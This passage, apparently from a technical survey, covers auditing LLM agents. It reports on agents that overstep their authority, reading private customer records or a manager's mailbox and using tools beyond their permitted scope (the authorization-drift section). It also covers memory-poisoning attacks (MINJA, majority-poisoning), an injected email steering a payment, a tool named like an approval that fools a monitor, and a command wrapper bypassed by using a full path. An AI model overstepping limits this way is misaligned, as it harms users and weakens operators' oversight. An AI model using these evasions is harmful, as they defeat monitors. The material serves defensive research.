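Inserting text is the only way to test an entry that retrieval missed, because the context contains nothing to remove. Changing the labelled source of a text can have a large effect. In an experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, identical wrong claims appeared either as the model's own thoughts or as text from a user, a tool or memory. Changing the label raised the rate of explicit corrections by 23 to 93 percentage points.

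A replay also has to start from the right state, which can be hard to check. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, using a fixed script in place of a model. They restored each state five times with the same random seed as the original run. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time.

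The snapshots had matching hashes but didn't include the position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original run. Comparing the copies only with each other would have missed the error, so an auditor should also replay the event unedited and compare it with the original trace. Checking only the final outcome would have missed it as well, because the script completed the tasks equally well in every case. Nobody has yet measured how much such differences affect an agent run by a model.

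### How MemAudit scores an entry

Tan and colleagues designed MemAudit for use after an agent has done something harmful. The auditor can rerun the agent and has its memory store $M$ and a record of the harmful event, which consists of a request $q^*$, the agent's output $y^*$ and the entries it retrieved. The auditor doesn't know whether an attacker planted any of the entries in $M$.

To estimate an entry's influence, the auditor removes it from the store and replays the request. Let $h$ be a function that gives 1 for a harmful result and 0 for a harmless one, and let $f$ and $R$ stand for the agent and its retrieval method, as before. The *counterfactual memory influence score* of entry $m$ is

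$$\text{CMIS}(m) = h(q^*, y^*) - h\bigl(q^*, f(q^*, R(q^*, M \setminus \{m\}))\bigr).$$

The score is 1 if removing the entry prevents the harm, and 0 if the agent does the same harm without it. The formula requires removing the entry from the store, not just from the prompt, so the harness searches again and may retrieve a similar entry instead. A score of 0 may therefore mean only that the agent had a substitute.

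A second score looks for entries that contradict their neighbours. MemAudit links entries with similar meanings and uses a small language model to detect contradictions between them. With $N(m)$ for the entries linked to $m$, $w$ for the strength of the contradiction and $\text{sim}$ for the similarity, the anomaly score is

$$\text{CAS}(m) = \sum_{m' \in N(m)} w(m, m')\,\text{sim}(m, m').$$

MemAudit puts both scores on a common scale, marked with a tilde, and combines them:

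$$\text{DS}(m) = \alpha\,\widetilde{\text{CMIS}}(m) + (1 - \alpha)\,\widetilde{\text{CAS}}(m), \qquad \alpha = 0.6.$$

The full procedure is:

1. Set the influence score of every entry to zero.
2. For each harmful event, remove one retrieved entry at a time, replay the event and add the result to that entry's influence score.
3. Compute the anomaly scores for the entire store.
4. Combine the two scores and rank the entries.
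5. Remove the entries at the top of the ranking, and test the agent again.

The store stays the same until the ranking is complete, so removing one entry can't affect the score of another.

### Scoring the refund

Suppose the agent retrieved entries A, B and C before it paid the $400. The store also held entry E from the operator, "Ask a manager before refunding more than $100", but the search missed it. The refund counts as harmful because nobody approved it, so $h(q^*, y^*) = 1$.

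The auditor removes each retrieved entry in turn. The agent still pays when entry A or entry C is removed, but it asks a manager first when entry B is removed. The influence score of entry B is therefore $1 - 0 = 1$, while the other two score $1 - 1 = 0$. Entry E stays at zero because it was never retrieved.

Entries B and E contradict each other. Their similarity is 0.8 and the contradiction weight is 0.9 in both directions, so each gets an anomaly score of 0.72. The auditor then divides by the highest score in the store, which raises both scores to 1. Entries A and C don't contradict any other entry.

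| Entry | Influence | Anomaly | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: refunds up to $500 are pre-approved | 1 | 1 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.0 |
| E: ask a manager above $100 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |
| A: production is read-only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C: staging database is db-2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MemAudit correctly ranks entry B first, but it ranks the operator's genuine rule second, because the contradiction between them doesn't show which entry is wrong. If the auditor removed the top two, the shop would lose the rule that could have prevented the refund. The combined score is useful for deciding what to inspect, but only the influence score is evidence about cause, so an audit report should give the two scores separately.

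### MemAudit's results

Tan and colleagues tested MemAudit on MINJA, an attack that plants memories through ordinary conversation. In the question-answering version, the planted memories told the agent to shift its multiple-choice answers whenever a question contained the word "food". In the shopping version, they steered requests for toothbrushes to one product, and the attack counted as successful only if the agent bought it. Planted entries made up 20 percent of the memory store in the question-answering version and 15 percent in the shopping version. The table shows how often the attack worked before the audit and after removing the entries that each score ranked highest.

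| Task and model | Before | Influence score only | Anomaly score only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 32.0% | 46.0% | 0.0% |
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% | 34.0% | 32.0% | 0.0% |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70.0% | 28.0% | 49.0% | 10.0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83.3% | 48.3% | 47.2% | 0.0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 80.0% | 46.1% | 45.0% | 0.0% |
| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80.0% | 45.6% | 50.0% | 0.0% |

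Deleting the same number of entries at random had little effect, so the improvement came from choosing the right ones. With replay alone, 28 to 48 percent of attacks still worked. Even in a test designed around planted memories, removing one entry at a time missed many of the entries that mattered.

The perfect scores also depend on the weight $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 0.4 or 0.8 instead of 0.6, 19 to 40 percent of attacks still succeeded. An auditor of a different agent wouldn't know in advance which weight to use.

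MemAudit stopped working when planted entries reached about a quarter of the store. At 25 percent, attacks on the question-answering agents succeeded 40 to 70 percent of the time after the audit. At 24 percent, attacks on the shopping agents succeeded 80 to 87 percent of the time, roughly matching the rate before any audit in the earlier test. With so many planted entries, removing one leaves others that can cause the same harm. The planted entries are also consistent with one another, so they no longer look anomalous. Tan and colleagues suggest restoring an earlier version of the store in such cases.

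The figures for DeepSeek on questions are inconsistent. With 20 percent of the store planted, the attack success rate after the audit is 10 percent in the main results but 0 percent in the test of different proportions. The models are also old by 2026 standards, and both tasks use the same family of attack. The results show that the method can work on isolated planted memories, but they provide little evidence about errors like entry B, which nobody planted and which may have no contradicting neighbour.

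### How many replays are enough

A model that samples its output may issue a refund in one run and refuse it in the next. Shah explains that setting the temperature (the usual control on randomness) to zero doesn't fully prevent this on hosted models, because the other requests the server is processing can cause small numerical differences. A local model that handles one request at a time with a fixed seed can repeat a run exactly.

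This randomness can give an irrelevant memory entry a high influence score. The audit starts with a run in which the harm occurred, and MemAudit compares that run with a single replay for each removal. Suppose the shop's agent pays such refunds half the time, whatever its memory contains. Any replay then has a 50 percent chance of ending without a refund, which gives the removed entry a score of 1. With three irrelevant entries, the chance that at least one gets a score of 1 is $1 - 0.5^3$, or 87.5 percent. Adding up scores from several events reduces the error, but an auditor investigating a single refund can't do that.

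The remedy is to replay the unedited event as well. *ReplayRCA* (2026) includes such a control in tests of whether changing an agent's action would have rescued a failed run. It restores the state before the action and continues several times from a proposed replacement, and also from the agent's own original action as a placebo. For a memory, the auditor would compare the refund rate $p_1$ with all entries present to the rate $p_0$ without entry B. A common approximation for the number of replays needed on each side is

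$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1 - p_1) + p_0(1 - p_0)}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}.$$

This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is none.

| Refund rate with entry B | Refund rate without it | Replays on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 17 |
| 80% | 50% | 36 |
| 60% | 50% | 385 |

If entry B completely determines whether the agent gives a refund, a few replays are enough. Four refunds in four replays with the entry and none in four without it would be unlikely to happen by chance (about 3 percent on a standard exact test). Three replays with the entry and three without would be too few to meet the usual 5 percent threshold.

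When the replays give mixed results, the auditor should report the estimated effect with a range. If the agent pays the refund in 18 of 20 replays with entry B and 8 of 20 without it, the estimated effect is 50 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 25 to 75. That would be good evidence that the entry made the refund more likely. It wouldn't prove that the agent would have refused the original request without the entry, since it still pays 40 percent of the time in those replays.

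An auditor who tests many entries needs a stricter threshold. With 20 irrelevant entries and a 5 percent false-alarm rate for each, the auditor should expect one false finding.

### When either of two entries would be enough

Removing one entry at a time fails when two entries could each have produced the action alone. Suppose the agent retrieved both entry B and entry D, "Settle small complaints at once with a refund", which it derived from B, and that it pays if it has either one.

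| Entries in the prompt | Does the agent pay? |
|---|---|
| B and D | Yes |
| D only | Yes |
| B only | Yes |
| Neither | No |

Removing entry B leaves entry D, so the agent still pays and entry B scores $1 - 1 = 0$. Entry D scores zero for the same reason. An auditor who removed only one entry at a time would conclude that neither entry caused the payment, although the agent would not have paid if both were missing. More replays wouldn't help, because the result is the same every time. *MemCredit* (2026), which measures how useful memories are to web agents, describes the same problem with two memories that contain the same necessary fact.

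Removing both entries together reveals the effect, but the auditor has to know which group to try. Entries with a common source are good candidates, so the auditor could use the lineage records to find B and D. Entries that the same writer saved within a short time are another possibility. *MemSentry* (2026) describes two defences: MemShield, which uses these signals to detect coordinated poisoning, and SMSR, which removes memories at random and combines the verdicts.

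Trying every possible group quickly becomes impractical. The table assumes 36 replays for each set of removed entries.

| Retrieved entries | One at a time | Every pair | Every subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 sets, 144 replays | 6 sets, 216 replays | 16 sets, 576 replays |
| 10 | 10 sets, 360 replays | 45 sets, 1,620 replays | 1,024 sets, 36,864 replays |
| 20 | 20 sets, 720 replays | 190 sets, 6,840 replays | 1,048,576 sets, about 38 million replays |

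The auditor can save work by removing all the entries first. If the agent pays just as often, memory made no overall difference, although one entry could still have offset another. If it stops paying, the auditor can put each entry back on its own. In the example, either entry B or entry D alone brings the refund back. For 20 entries, this requires 21 sets in addition to the unedited control. This method finds entries that are sufficient alone, while removing entries one at a time finds those that the action needed. Neither method finds every combination.

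### Sharing the credit with Shapley values

A *Shapley value*, an idea from game theory, gives each entry its average effect over all the orders in which the auditor could add the entries. Let $v(S)$ be the refund rate when the agent has only the entries in set $S$, and let $n$ be the total number of entries. The value for entry $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

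where the sum covers every set that doesn't contain $i$. With entries B and D there are only two orders. If B comes first, it raises the refund rate from 0 to 1, and D adds nothing. If D comes first, it gets the full credit. Averaging gives each a value of 0.5, and the two values add up to the total effect of 1.

For longer lists, the auditor can sample some of the orders. Shah does this for the steps of an agent's run, and checks the method on an artificial case where a failure occurs only if two steps both go wrong. The method gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45 and an irrelevant third step about 0, for a total of 0.909 against a correct value of 0.91. Sampling still requires many replays. With 20 entries, one order involves 21 sets, so 100 orders involve 2,100, each with its own replays. Shah's method reruns repeated sets, because reusing the old results would make the estimate look more certain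 than it is.

Shapley values can hide something the auditor needs to know. If the agent paid only when it had both B and D, each would again receive 0.5. But in that case deleting either entry would stop the refunds, while in the original example the operator has to delete both. The auditor should therefore keep the results for the individual sets. *MemCredit* takes this route and estimates a memory's effect for a particular set of other memories:

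$$\Delta_i(S) = v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S).$$

For entry B, the effect is 1 when entry D is absent and 0 when it is present. *MemCredit* does the same calculation with a measure of task success instead of the refund rate.

### Predicting influence before the agent acts

Even a few replays take too long while a customer is waiting, so Pan and colleagues run the replays in advance and train a model to predict their results. DriftGuard works in two stages.

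In the first stage, the researchers restore an agent to the point before an action and continue it twice, once with its original memories and once with one memory rewritten. A language model rewrites that memory, removing any suspected harmful instruction and keeping the useful facts. The researchers then record whether the rewrite changed the action, stopped an attack, prevented a policy violation or allowed the task to succeed. They repeat each comparison three times and take the majority result for each effect.

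The second stage trains a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to estimate the probability of each effect from the request, the history so far and the retrieved memories. While the agent runs, DriftGuard scores every retrieved memory before each action. If any of the four probabilities reaches a threshold, a larger model rewrites the memory before the agent sees it.

DriftGuard added 1.52 seconds per task, compared with 6.19 seconds for A-MemGuard, an earlier defence. Running actual replays took roughly 20 times as long as DriftGuard. On one benchmark, an attack with dormant memories succeeded 77.4 percent of the time without a defence, 11.7 percent with A-MemGuard and 3.3 percent with DriftGuard. The agent completed 11.5 percent of tasks without a defence and 56.1 percent with DriftGuard.

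These are good results for a defence, but a flag from DriftGuard is weak evidence that a memory caused an action. On MPBench, the hardest of the detection benchmarks, about 4 percent of the memories were influential. DriftGuard found 55 percent of them at a setting that wrongly flagged 10 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 memories, that would be about 23 correct flags and 96 false ones. The defence tests also used low thresholds, triggering a rewrite at an estimated probability of 3.3 to 9.3 percent, depending on the benchmark.

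The three repetitions also leave individual training labels imprecise. If rewriting a memory changes the action in 40 percent of comparisons, a majority vote of three will show no change about 65 percent of the time. Such errors matter less in training, where they partly average out over many examples, than in an audit of a single refund, where they can't. Going from one repetition to three improved a standard measure of detection quality from 0.582 to 0.614, and further repetitions didn't help.

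Pan and colleagues acknowledge that changing one memory at a time misses interactions between memories. In the shop, the replays would label both B and D as harmless, and DriftGuard would learn from those labels. DriftGuard also complicates the record because the agent may receive a rewritten memory that doesn't match the store, so the harness would need to log both versions.

### Comparing the reasoning from different memories

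*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looks for memories that lead the agent to reason differently than its other retrieved memories do. For each retrieved memory, a model explains how that memory alone bears on the request, and software reduces the explanation to a chain of facts and relations. A-MemGuard compares the chains, drops any memory whose chain differs too much from the others, and saves the rejected chain as a "lesson" in a separate store. Before the agent acts, A-MemGuard compares the agent's plan with these lessons and has the agent revise the plan if it resembles one.

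This is similar to putting entries back one at a time, but it compares explanations rather than actions. It can therefore identify which memory differs from the others, but it can't show that this memory changed what the agent did.

Wei and colleagues report that A-MemGuard reduced attack success by more than 95 percent. That figure fits the retrieval stage of an attack on an agent that works with health records, where success fell from 100 percent to about 2 percent or less. Success measured by the agent's final action fell from 100 percent to 36.2 percent in two of the four configurations, and to 12.8 and 6.4 percent in the other two. The success rate of the MINJA attack fell from about 67 percent to 26 percent with GPT-4o-mini and 23 percent with Llama-3.1-8B, both of which are small, older models.

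The method needs enough sound memories for comparison. In one configuration, retrieving eight memories instead of two reduced the final attack success rate from 42.1 to 4.3 percent. The adaptation tested in *MemForm* (2026) skips the check when there is only one memory, because there is nothing to compare it with. If most of the retrieved memories are wrong, the comparison is biased towards them. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack that adds many consistent false entries to the store until they form the majority.

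The same thing could happen in the shop without an attacker. Suppose the agent has derived several notes from entry B, all favouring quick refunds, and retrieves them along with entry E, the operator's rule about asking a manager. Entry E would then be the outlier, and A-MemGuard could drop it and save the reasoning based on it as a mistake to avoid.

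## Checking actions against the declared context

To check whether an agent followed its instructions, an auditor needs rules specific enough that a trace can show a violation. Entry A in the online shop's memory, "Production is read-only", is close to such a rule, but it doesn't define production or list the commands that count as writing. Someone has to decide both before checking the entry against a trace, and those decisions can change the verdict.

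### Turning "production is read-only" into a rule

The sentence becomes checkable once it is a condition on a single tool call. For a call $c$ at time $t$,

$$\text{violation}(c,t) = \text{write}(c) \wedge \text{prod}(c,t) \wedge \text{force}(t) \wedge \neg\,\text{exempt}(c,t).$$

In words, the call changes data, its target is a production machine at that moment, the operator's rule is in force, and nobody authorised to make an exception has made one.

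A tool's name rarely shows whether a call is a write, because one database tool usually runs both queries and updates, so the check has to read the command itself. An UPDATE changes data, while a SELECT normally doesn't, although it can call a stored function that does. Agent frameworks may not make this check by default. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of three frameworks that all controlled which tools an agent could use, but none checked the arguments of each call by default.

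Identifying the target takes similar care, because the log contains the name "db-2" and not the word "production". Suppose db-2 was a staging machine in March, and the team gave that name to a production machine on 1 July.

| Call | Does it change data? | Is the target in production? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELECT on db-2, 10 July | No | Yes | Complies |
| UPDATE on db-2, 20 March | Yes | No | Complies |
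| UPDATE on db-2, 10 July | Yes | Yes | Violates |
| A stock-update script on db-2, 10 July | The log doesn't show | Yes | Undecided |

If a checker can only pass or fail a call, its verdict on the script would be a guess. If it can also mark the call as undecided, the auditor knows to look at the database's own log of changes.

The July update breaks the rule even if the agent meant to write to staging. The audit report should still mention the outdated address, since that is what the operator has to fix.

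### "Be careful with customer data"

This instruction names no tool, target or time, and no point at which care becomes carelessness. An auditor can only replace it with narrower rules, for example:

- Do not email a customer's details to anyone except that customer.
- Do not write names or payment details to log files.
- Ask before exporting more than 100 customer records.

A program can check these, at least in part, but an agent could obey all three and still be careless, for example by loading the entire customer table to answer a question about one order. The auditor also made up the limit of 100. The operator should therefore approve the narrower rules, preferably before anyone looks at the trace, because an auditor who has already seen an export of 120 records can set the limit to make it pass or fail.

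A language model can do some checks that code can't. Shah and Kathrotia describe systems in which a model only extracts attributes, and a fixed rule then allows or denies the action. In the shop, the model could decide whether an attachment contains customer data, and code would block the email if it did and the recipient was someone else. The model can still misclassify the attachment, but the auditor can see which attribute led to the decision.

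### How many written rules have a matching control

*When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) estimates that 84 to 96 percent of security rules in instruction files lack a matching control. Yan collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files and extracted 4,661 lines or sentences containing words such as "must" and "never". A language model classified 870 of them as security rules and compared each with the controls Claude Code offers.

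A control counted as a match only if it covered the whole rule, including the action, the target, the condition that makes the action wrong and the person who has to approve it. The model found matches for 16.6 percent of the rules. Two security practitioners checked a sample of 180 extracts, and their stricter labels gave an estimate of 4.4 percent (95 percent interval, 2.6 to 6.7).

| Rule in a file | Is there a matching control? | Reason |
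|---|---|---|
| Do not run `rails credentials` | Yes | A permission rule can block that exact command |
| Never commit secrets or tokens | No | The controls match commands and file paths, and don't search the content of a commit |
| Run `npm publish` only when cutting a release | No | A control can block the command or ask every time, but can't tell whether a release is under way |

The other rules may still be enforced. Yan counted only controls that need no extra code, which excludes, for example, a scanner that a team may use to enforce "never commit secrets". Yan also didn't check whether the developers had turned on the controls that did match. The exact share is uncertain too, because the extraction method found about two-thirds of the security rules in a sample of complete files, and the model's estimate rose to 25.1 percent in a second collection of files.

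An auditor can't tell from a rule's wording whether a control enforces it. By the model's count, 23 percent of rules with "never" had a matching control, compared with 19 percent of those with "do not" and 7 percent of those with "must". Yan describes the file as a write-only channel because developers who add a rule get no feedback on whether anything will enforce it. An auditor therefore needs a separate list that pairs each rule with its control, and has to test the agent's actions against any rule that has none.

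### Generating checks from instruction files

Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, describes a system that turns instruction files for coding agents into programs that check the agent's work:

1. **Find the scope.** ContextCov splits the file along its headings. If "Use pytest" appears under "Backend" and "Testing", a language model rewrites it as a complete sentence about backend tests, so the rule doesn't spread to the rest of the project.
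2. **Sort the rules.** Some concern commands, some concern patterns in the code, and some concern the structure of the project, such as which part may import which. The remaining rules are design principles that require judgment.
3. **Write the checks.** Claude Code generates a short Python program for each rule of the first three types, and a set of review criteria for each design principle. ContextCov stores the checks with the original sentences, and developers can edit them.
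4. **Run the checks.** A small wrapper intercepts commands such as `npm`, stops a forbidden one and tells the agent which rule it broke. Other checks inspect the code. For design principles, a model issues warnings but doesn't block anything.

The generated code shows how the system interpreted each sentence. ContextCov interprets ambiguous rules strictly, so "Use pnpm" blocks three other package managers throughout the project. A developer who meant the rule to apply to only one directory can find the mistake in the check and correct the original sentence.

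An agent that calls a program by its full path would bypass the wrapper, because the wrapper relies on the list of directories that the shell searches for programs. Sharma presents ContextCov as protection against a well-meaning agent's mistakes, not as a security barrier.

Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects. A model wrote the instruction files for the study, using the projects' existing documentation and settings. The agent's final code had no violations in 88.3 percent of tasks with ContextCov, 67.0 percent with only the instruction file, and 50.3 percent when another model reviewed the code and gave feedback.

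These scores come from ContextCov's own checks, so they favour an agent that has just used those checks to correct its work. When the reviewing model graded the final code instead, it found 30.1 percent of ContextCov's results clean and 29.2 percent of the results without feedback. The checks also raise false alarms, since human reviewers upheld 82.8 percent of 384 violations that the checks had found in the projects' existing code. There is stronger evidence that enforcement didn't hurt the agent's work, because on the benchmark's standard tests the agent solved 57.3 percent of the tasks with ContextCov and 53.0 percent without feedback.

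### Rules about the order of events

An auditor can't judge a refund from the payment call alone if the rule requires an earlier approval. *Temporal logic* is a notation for rules about what has to happen before or after something else. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, used it to write five general rules, for deleting things, disabling protections, moving money, sending data out and changing settings or devices. Each requires a prior approval. The rule for destructive actions is

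$$\square\,\forall a.\ \bigl(\text{destructive}(a) \rightarrow \blacklozenge\,\text{approved}(a)\bigr).$$

The square means "at every point in the trace", and the black diamond means "at some earlier point". Whenever the agent takes a destructive action $a$, an approval of $a$ has to appear earlier in the log.

The researchers used recorded runs from existing benchmarks rather than running agents themselves, and checked them with MonPoly, a program that compares logs with formulas of this kind. STAC contains 483 attacks whose steps look harmless on their own, and the rules flagged 71.8 percent of them. AgentDojo tests whether instructions hidden in emails and other content can mislead an agent. The rules flagged 70.1 percent of its successful attacks, but also 36 of 123 harmless runs, which is the 29.3 percent that Shah and Kathrotia cite.

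The false alarms occur because the user in AgentDojo sends only one message, at the start, and so cannot approve a proposed action later. The rule about money therefore flags every payment. In the banking tasks, where payments are part of the job, the five rules flagged 79.2 percent of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of risky keywords would have produced the same verdicts.

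Other agent logs do contain approvals. In τ-bench, a benchmark whose policy requires agents to get the user's confirmation before changing anything, explicit permission preceded the change in 52.5 percent of 1,980 runs. But τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it is unsuitable for measuring attack detection.

A monitor can also mistake something else for an approval. One STAC run has four calls: a database search, a read, a call named `confirm_for_deletion` and a deletion. The monitor counted the third call as an approval because of its name, so it raised no alarm, even though every run in STAC is an attack. The shop's monitor would make a similar mistake if it accepted "pre-approved" in entry B in place of an approval recorded by the harness.

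### Two payments with the same tool calls

Kekatos and colleagues compare two banking runs that show how much the history of a payment matters. In both, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the first, the inbox contains an invoice from a supplier whose account number appears in the past transactions. In the second, an email tells the agent to "pay the March difference" to an account number that appears only in that email.

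The two payment calls look equally ordinary, but a rule about the recipient $p$ separates them:

$$\square\,\forall p.\ \bigl(\text{transfer}(p) \rightarrow \blacklozenge\,\text{known}(p)\bigr).$$

The narrower rule counts an account as "known" only if it appeared earlier as a sender or recipient in the account data, not if it was merely mentioned in an email. Compared with the general rule about moving money, it reduced false alarms from 44 to 24 percent of harmless banking runs, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2 to 70.0 percent. The false-alarm percentages come from only 25 runs. In a larger set of 700 harmless runs, recorded with many models, the narrower rule removed 75 false alarms.

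It would still flag the first payment to any new supplier, when it would be reasonable to ask the user for confirmation but not to report a violation.

Temporal logic can also limit the age of an approval. Under a 24-hour limit, consent given 12 hours ago permits an export, but consent given 48 hours ago doesn't. Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs to demonstrate this, because none of the three attack and safety collections they examined recorded real times. They propose that each event in a log have 12 fields, including the time, the recipient, the source of the information, the approval's identifier and the state before and after the action.

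The five rules miss some failures even when the log is complete. They caught only 23.6 percent of the unsafe records in R-Judge, a collection that includes many cases of bad advice, misinformation and privacy leaks. The harm in such cases usually depends on what a text means, so someone has to read it.

### Judging a trace by reading it

A model judge receives the rule and the relevant part of the trace, then gives a verdict. It needs at least four options: followed, broken, not applicable and impossible to tell. Suppose the shop's agent runs 100 sessions, touches production in five of them and breaks entry A in two. If the judge counts the other 95 sessions as compliant, the agent scores 98 percent, even though it followed the rule in 60 percent of the sessions where the rule applied.

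"Followed" also doesn't mean that the rule had any influence, since an agent with no reason to write to production would comply anyway.

In Sharma's study, a model judge agreed with human reviewers on 85.4 percent of the sampled violations, but a judge that upheld every violation would have agreed with them on 82.8 percent. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.61, where 1 is perfect. The model could recognize some false alarms, but an auditor shouldn't rely on it alone for a serious finding.

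Developers can also review compliance while the agent works. In *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 developers who regularly use coding agents. Eleven said that as their instruction files grew, they couldn't confirm which rules the agent had followed, especially when entries conflicted. Ten inspected the code only when the results were wrong.

MemoSync shows the developer which memory entries the agent has selected for each turn. The developer can change the selection, watch how the agent applies the rules, interrupt it and check the final output against the rules. Each entry belongs to a person, a project or a session. When the developer moves to another project, MemoSync proposes which rules should carry over and lets the developer review them.

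In an experiment with 132 people, Zhang and colleagues compared MemoSync with an automatic memory and with files that developers maintained themselves. The MemoSync group performed significantly better on the programming tasks. On average, what the developer and the agent had in memory also agreed most closely in this group, which the researchers attributed mainly to more accurate monitoring, based on an exploratory analysis. Participants did more checking but didn't report a greater workload. Nine other developers then used the system on their own projects for a week.

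The study is good evidence that people can review an agent's memory as part of normal work. It is weaker evidence about whether a particular rule shaped a particular output, because MemoSync relies on the agent to report which entries it used.

### Testing what an agent claims it can do

A log covers only the situations an agent has encountered, so an auditor can send test requests to learn what it would do in others. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) presents AgentTrust, an open-source tool that uses such requests to check agents against their *agent cards*, the documents in which agents list their skills so that other agents can delegate work to them.

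For an agent whose card offers current weather, AgentTrust generates requests of three kinds:

- **In scope:** "What's the weather in Paris?"
- **Out of scope:** a request to schedule a meeting.
- **Near miss:** a question about how much snow Boston got last winter, which concerns weather but not current conditions.

A model scores each reply from 0 to 1, and AgentTrust adjusts the score after comparing the reply with the tools the agent used. The in-scope requests show which tools the agent normally needs.

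| What the trace shows | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| No violation | The model's score stands |
| A declared tool used for an out-of-scope request | The score falls by half |
| No tool call where the agent normally makes one | The reply scores zero |
| A tool outside the declared skills | The agent's whole trust score falls to zero |

The trace can show violations that don't appear in the reply. An agent might use a tool that its card doesn't cover, then refuse the request with "I can only help with weather-related queries". It might also answer a question about the weather in Tokyo from general knowledge instead of looking it up.

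Red Hat reports that violations cluster around the near misses but gives no error rates. The tool tests only single exchanges, so it would not catch an agent that forgets a rule late in a long session. Red Hat also warns that the judging model may share weaknesses with the agent, and that the test requests may not exercise every legitimate tool when an agent has dozens.

An agent card describes abilities, so the shop's card might list "issues refunds" without specifying who has to approve them. The auditor could write more test requests based on the operator's rules. One customer would ask for a $400 refund with a manager's approval on file, another would ask for the same refund without it, and a third would ask for $400 in store credit. The last request tests whether the agent applies the approval rule to store credit, which costs the shop about as much as a refund. These tests should run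 on a copy of the payment system, with the same memory entries as the live agent.

| Rule | Monitor | Judge | Test requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production is read-only | Works well if the log identifies the machine | Adds little | Show whether the agent writes when a user asks it to |
| Refunds need approval | Works well if approvals have their own records | May accept the agent's claim that someone approved | Show whether the agent pays without an approval |
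| Be careful with customer data | Can check only the narrower substitutes | Needed, with human review | Show how the agent responds to a few tempting requests |

### Duties the agent didn't carry out

An agent can break a rule by doing nothing. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) examines *unfulfilled obligations*, which are safety-critical actions that an agent should have taken but didn't. In its tests of GLM-5.3, 56.92 percent of runs had an unfulfilled obligation and 30.00 percent had a forbidden action. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, assigned these labels, and a different labeller might produce different percentages.

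Current judges often miss such failures. According to Shah and Kathrotia, ready-made models found at most 49 percent of the omissions in their coding and terminal runs. Omissions are hard to detect because no line in the trace records them. The judge needs a record of the duty, and it has to identify the event that triggered the duty and then check whether the required action appears in the rest of the run. If compaction removed the duty from the prompt, a judge that sees only the later prompts lacks the information to make that check.

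A duty that comes before an action, such as making a backup before a migration, has the same form as the approval rule. A duty that comes afterwards needs a deadline. Suppose the shop's agent has to notify each customer within 24 hours of a refund $r$:

$$\square\,\forall r.\ \bigl(\text{refund}(r) \rightarrow \lozenge_{[0,\,24\text{h}]}\,\text{notify}(r)\bigr).$$

The white diamond means "at some later point", here within 24 hours. If the agent pays at 4 p.m. and the log ends at 6 p.m. without a message, the agent hasn't yet complied with the rule or broken it. The auditor has to mark the duty as pending and check the next session. Without a deadline, the auditor could not prove a violation from any finite log, because the agent might still send the message later.

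### Overreach without an attacker

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that exceed their authority because extra access seems useful. In its opening example, a user asks for a follow-up email. The agent already has the contact record it needs, but it also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

They describe the limits of a task as $B = (D, T, S, H)$, for the permitted data, tools, scope and duration. If $\varphi(a_i, B)$ is 1 when action $a_i$ exceeds a limit and 0 when it doesn't, a run of $n$ actions contains *authorization drift* when

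$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varphi(a_i, B) > 0$$

and no attacker induced the violation. A single action is therefore enough.

| Type of drift | What the agent exceeds | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The information it may read | Reads a customer's whole history to answer a question about one order |
| Tool | The tools it may use | Uses an administrator's tool to look up a delivery |
| Scope | The task it received | Changes an address after a request to check it |
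| Time | How long it may continue | Schedules weekly checks after a request for one |

The benchmark has 648 tasks, each with a permitted way to finish and a tempting but unauthorized shortcut. The results of permitted tool calls include a detail that makes the shortcut seem like a natural next step but doesn't tell the agent to take it. A program detects drift by comparing the agent's calls with a list of violations for each task, and a model judges whether the agent completed the task. The table shows five of the 13 models.

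| Model | Tasks completed | Runs with drift | Completed without drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

The models that completed the most tasks also overstepped often, mostly by reading too much data. Llama-4-Maverick rarely overstepped and would rank first in an audit that looked only at violations, but it also rarely completed a task. For 86 percent of the tasks analyzed, at least one run finished without drift, so overstepping was usually avoidable.

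These rates don't estimate how often agents overreach in ordinary use. Every task contains a temptation, and an automatic filter accepted a task only if the agent gave in to one in at least two of eight trial runs. Half of the trial runs used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model with the highest drift rate in the table, so the selection may have inflated that model's rate. When people checked 20 tasks, they found the permitted route feasible in only 70 percent.

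The limits in this benchmark also come partly from unwritten professional norms, so an agent can drift without breaking any rule in its declared context. An audit report should list such actions separately from breaches of written rules, because the operator may need to write a rule before anyone can blame the agent for ignoring it.

### When instructions conflict

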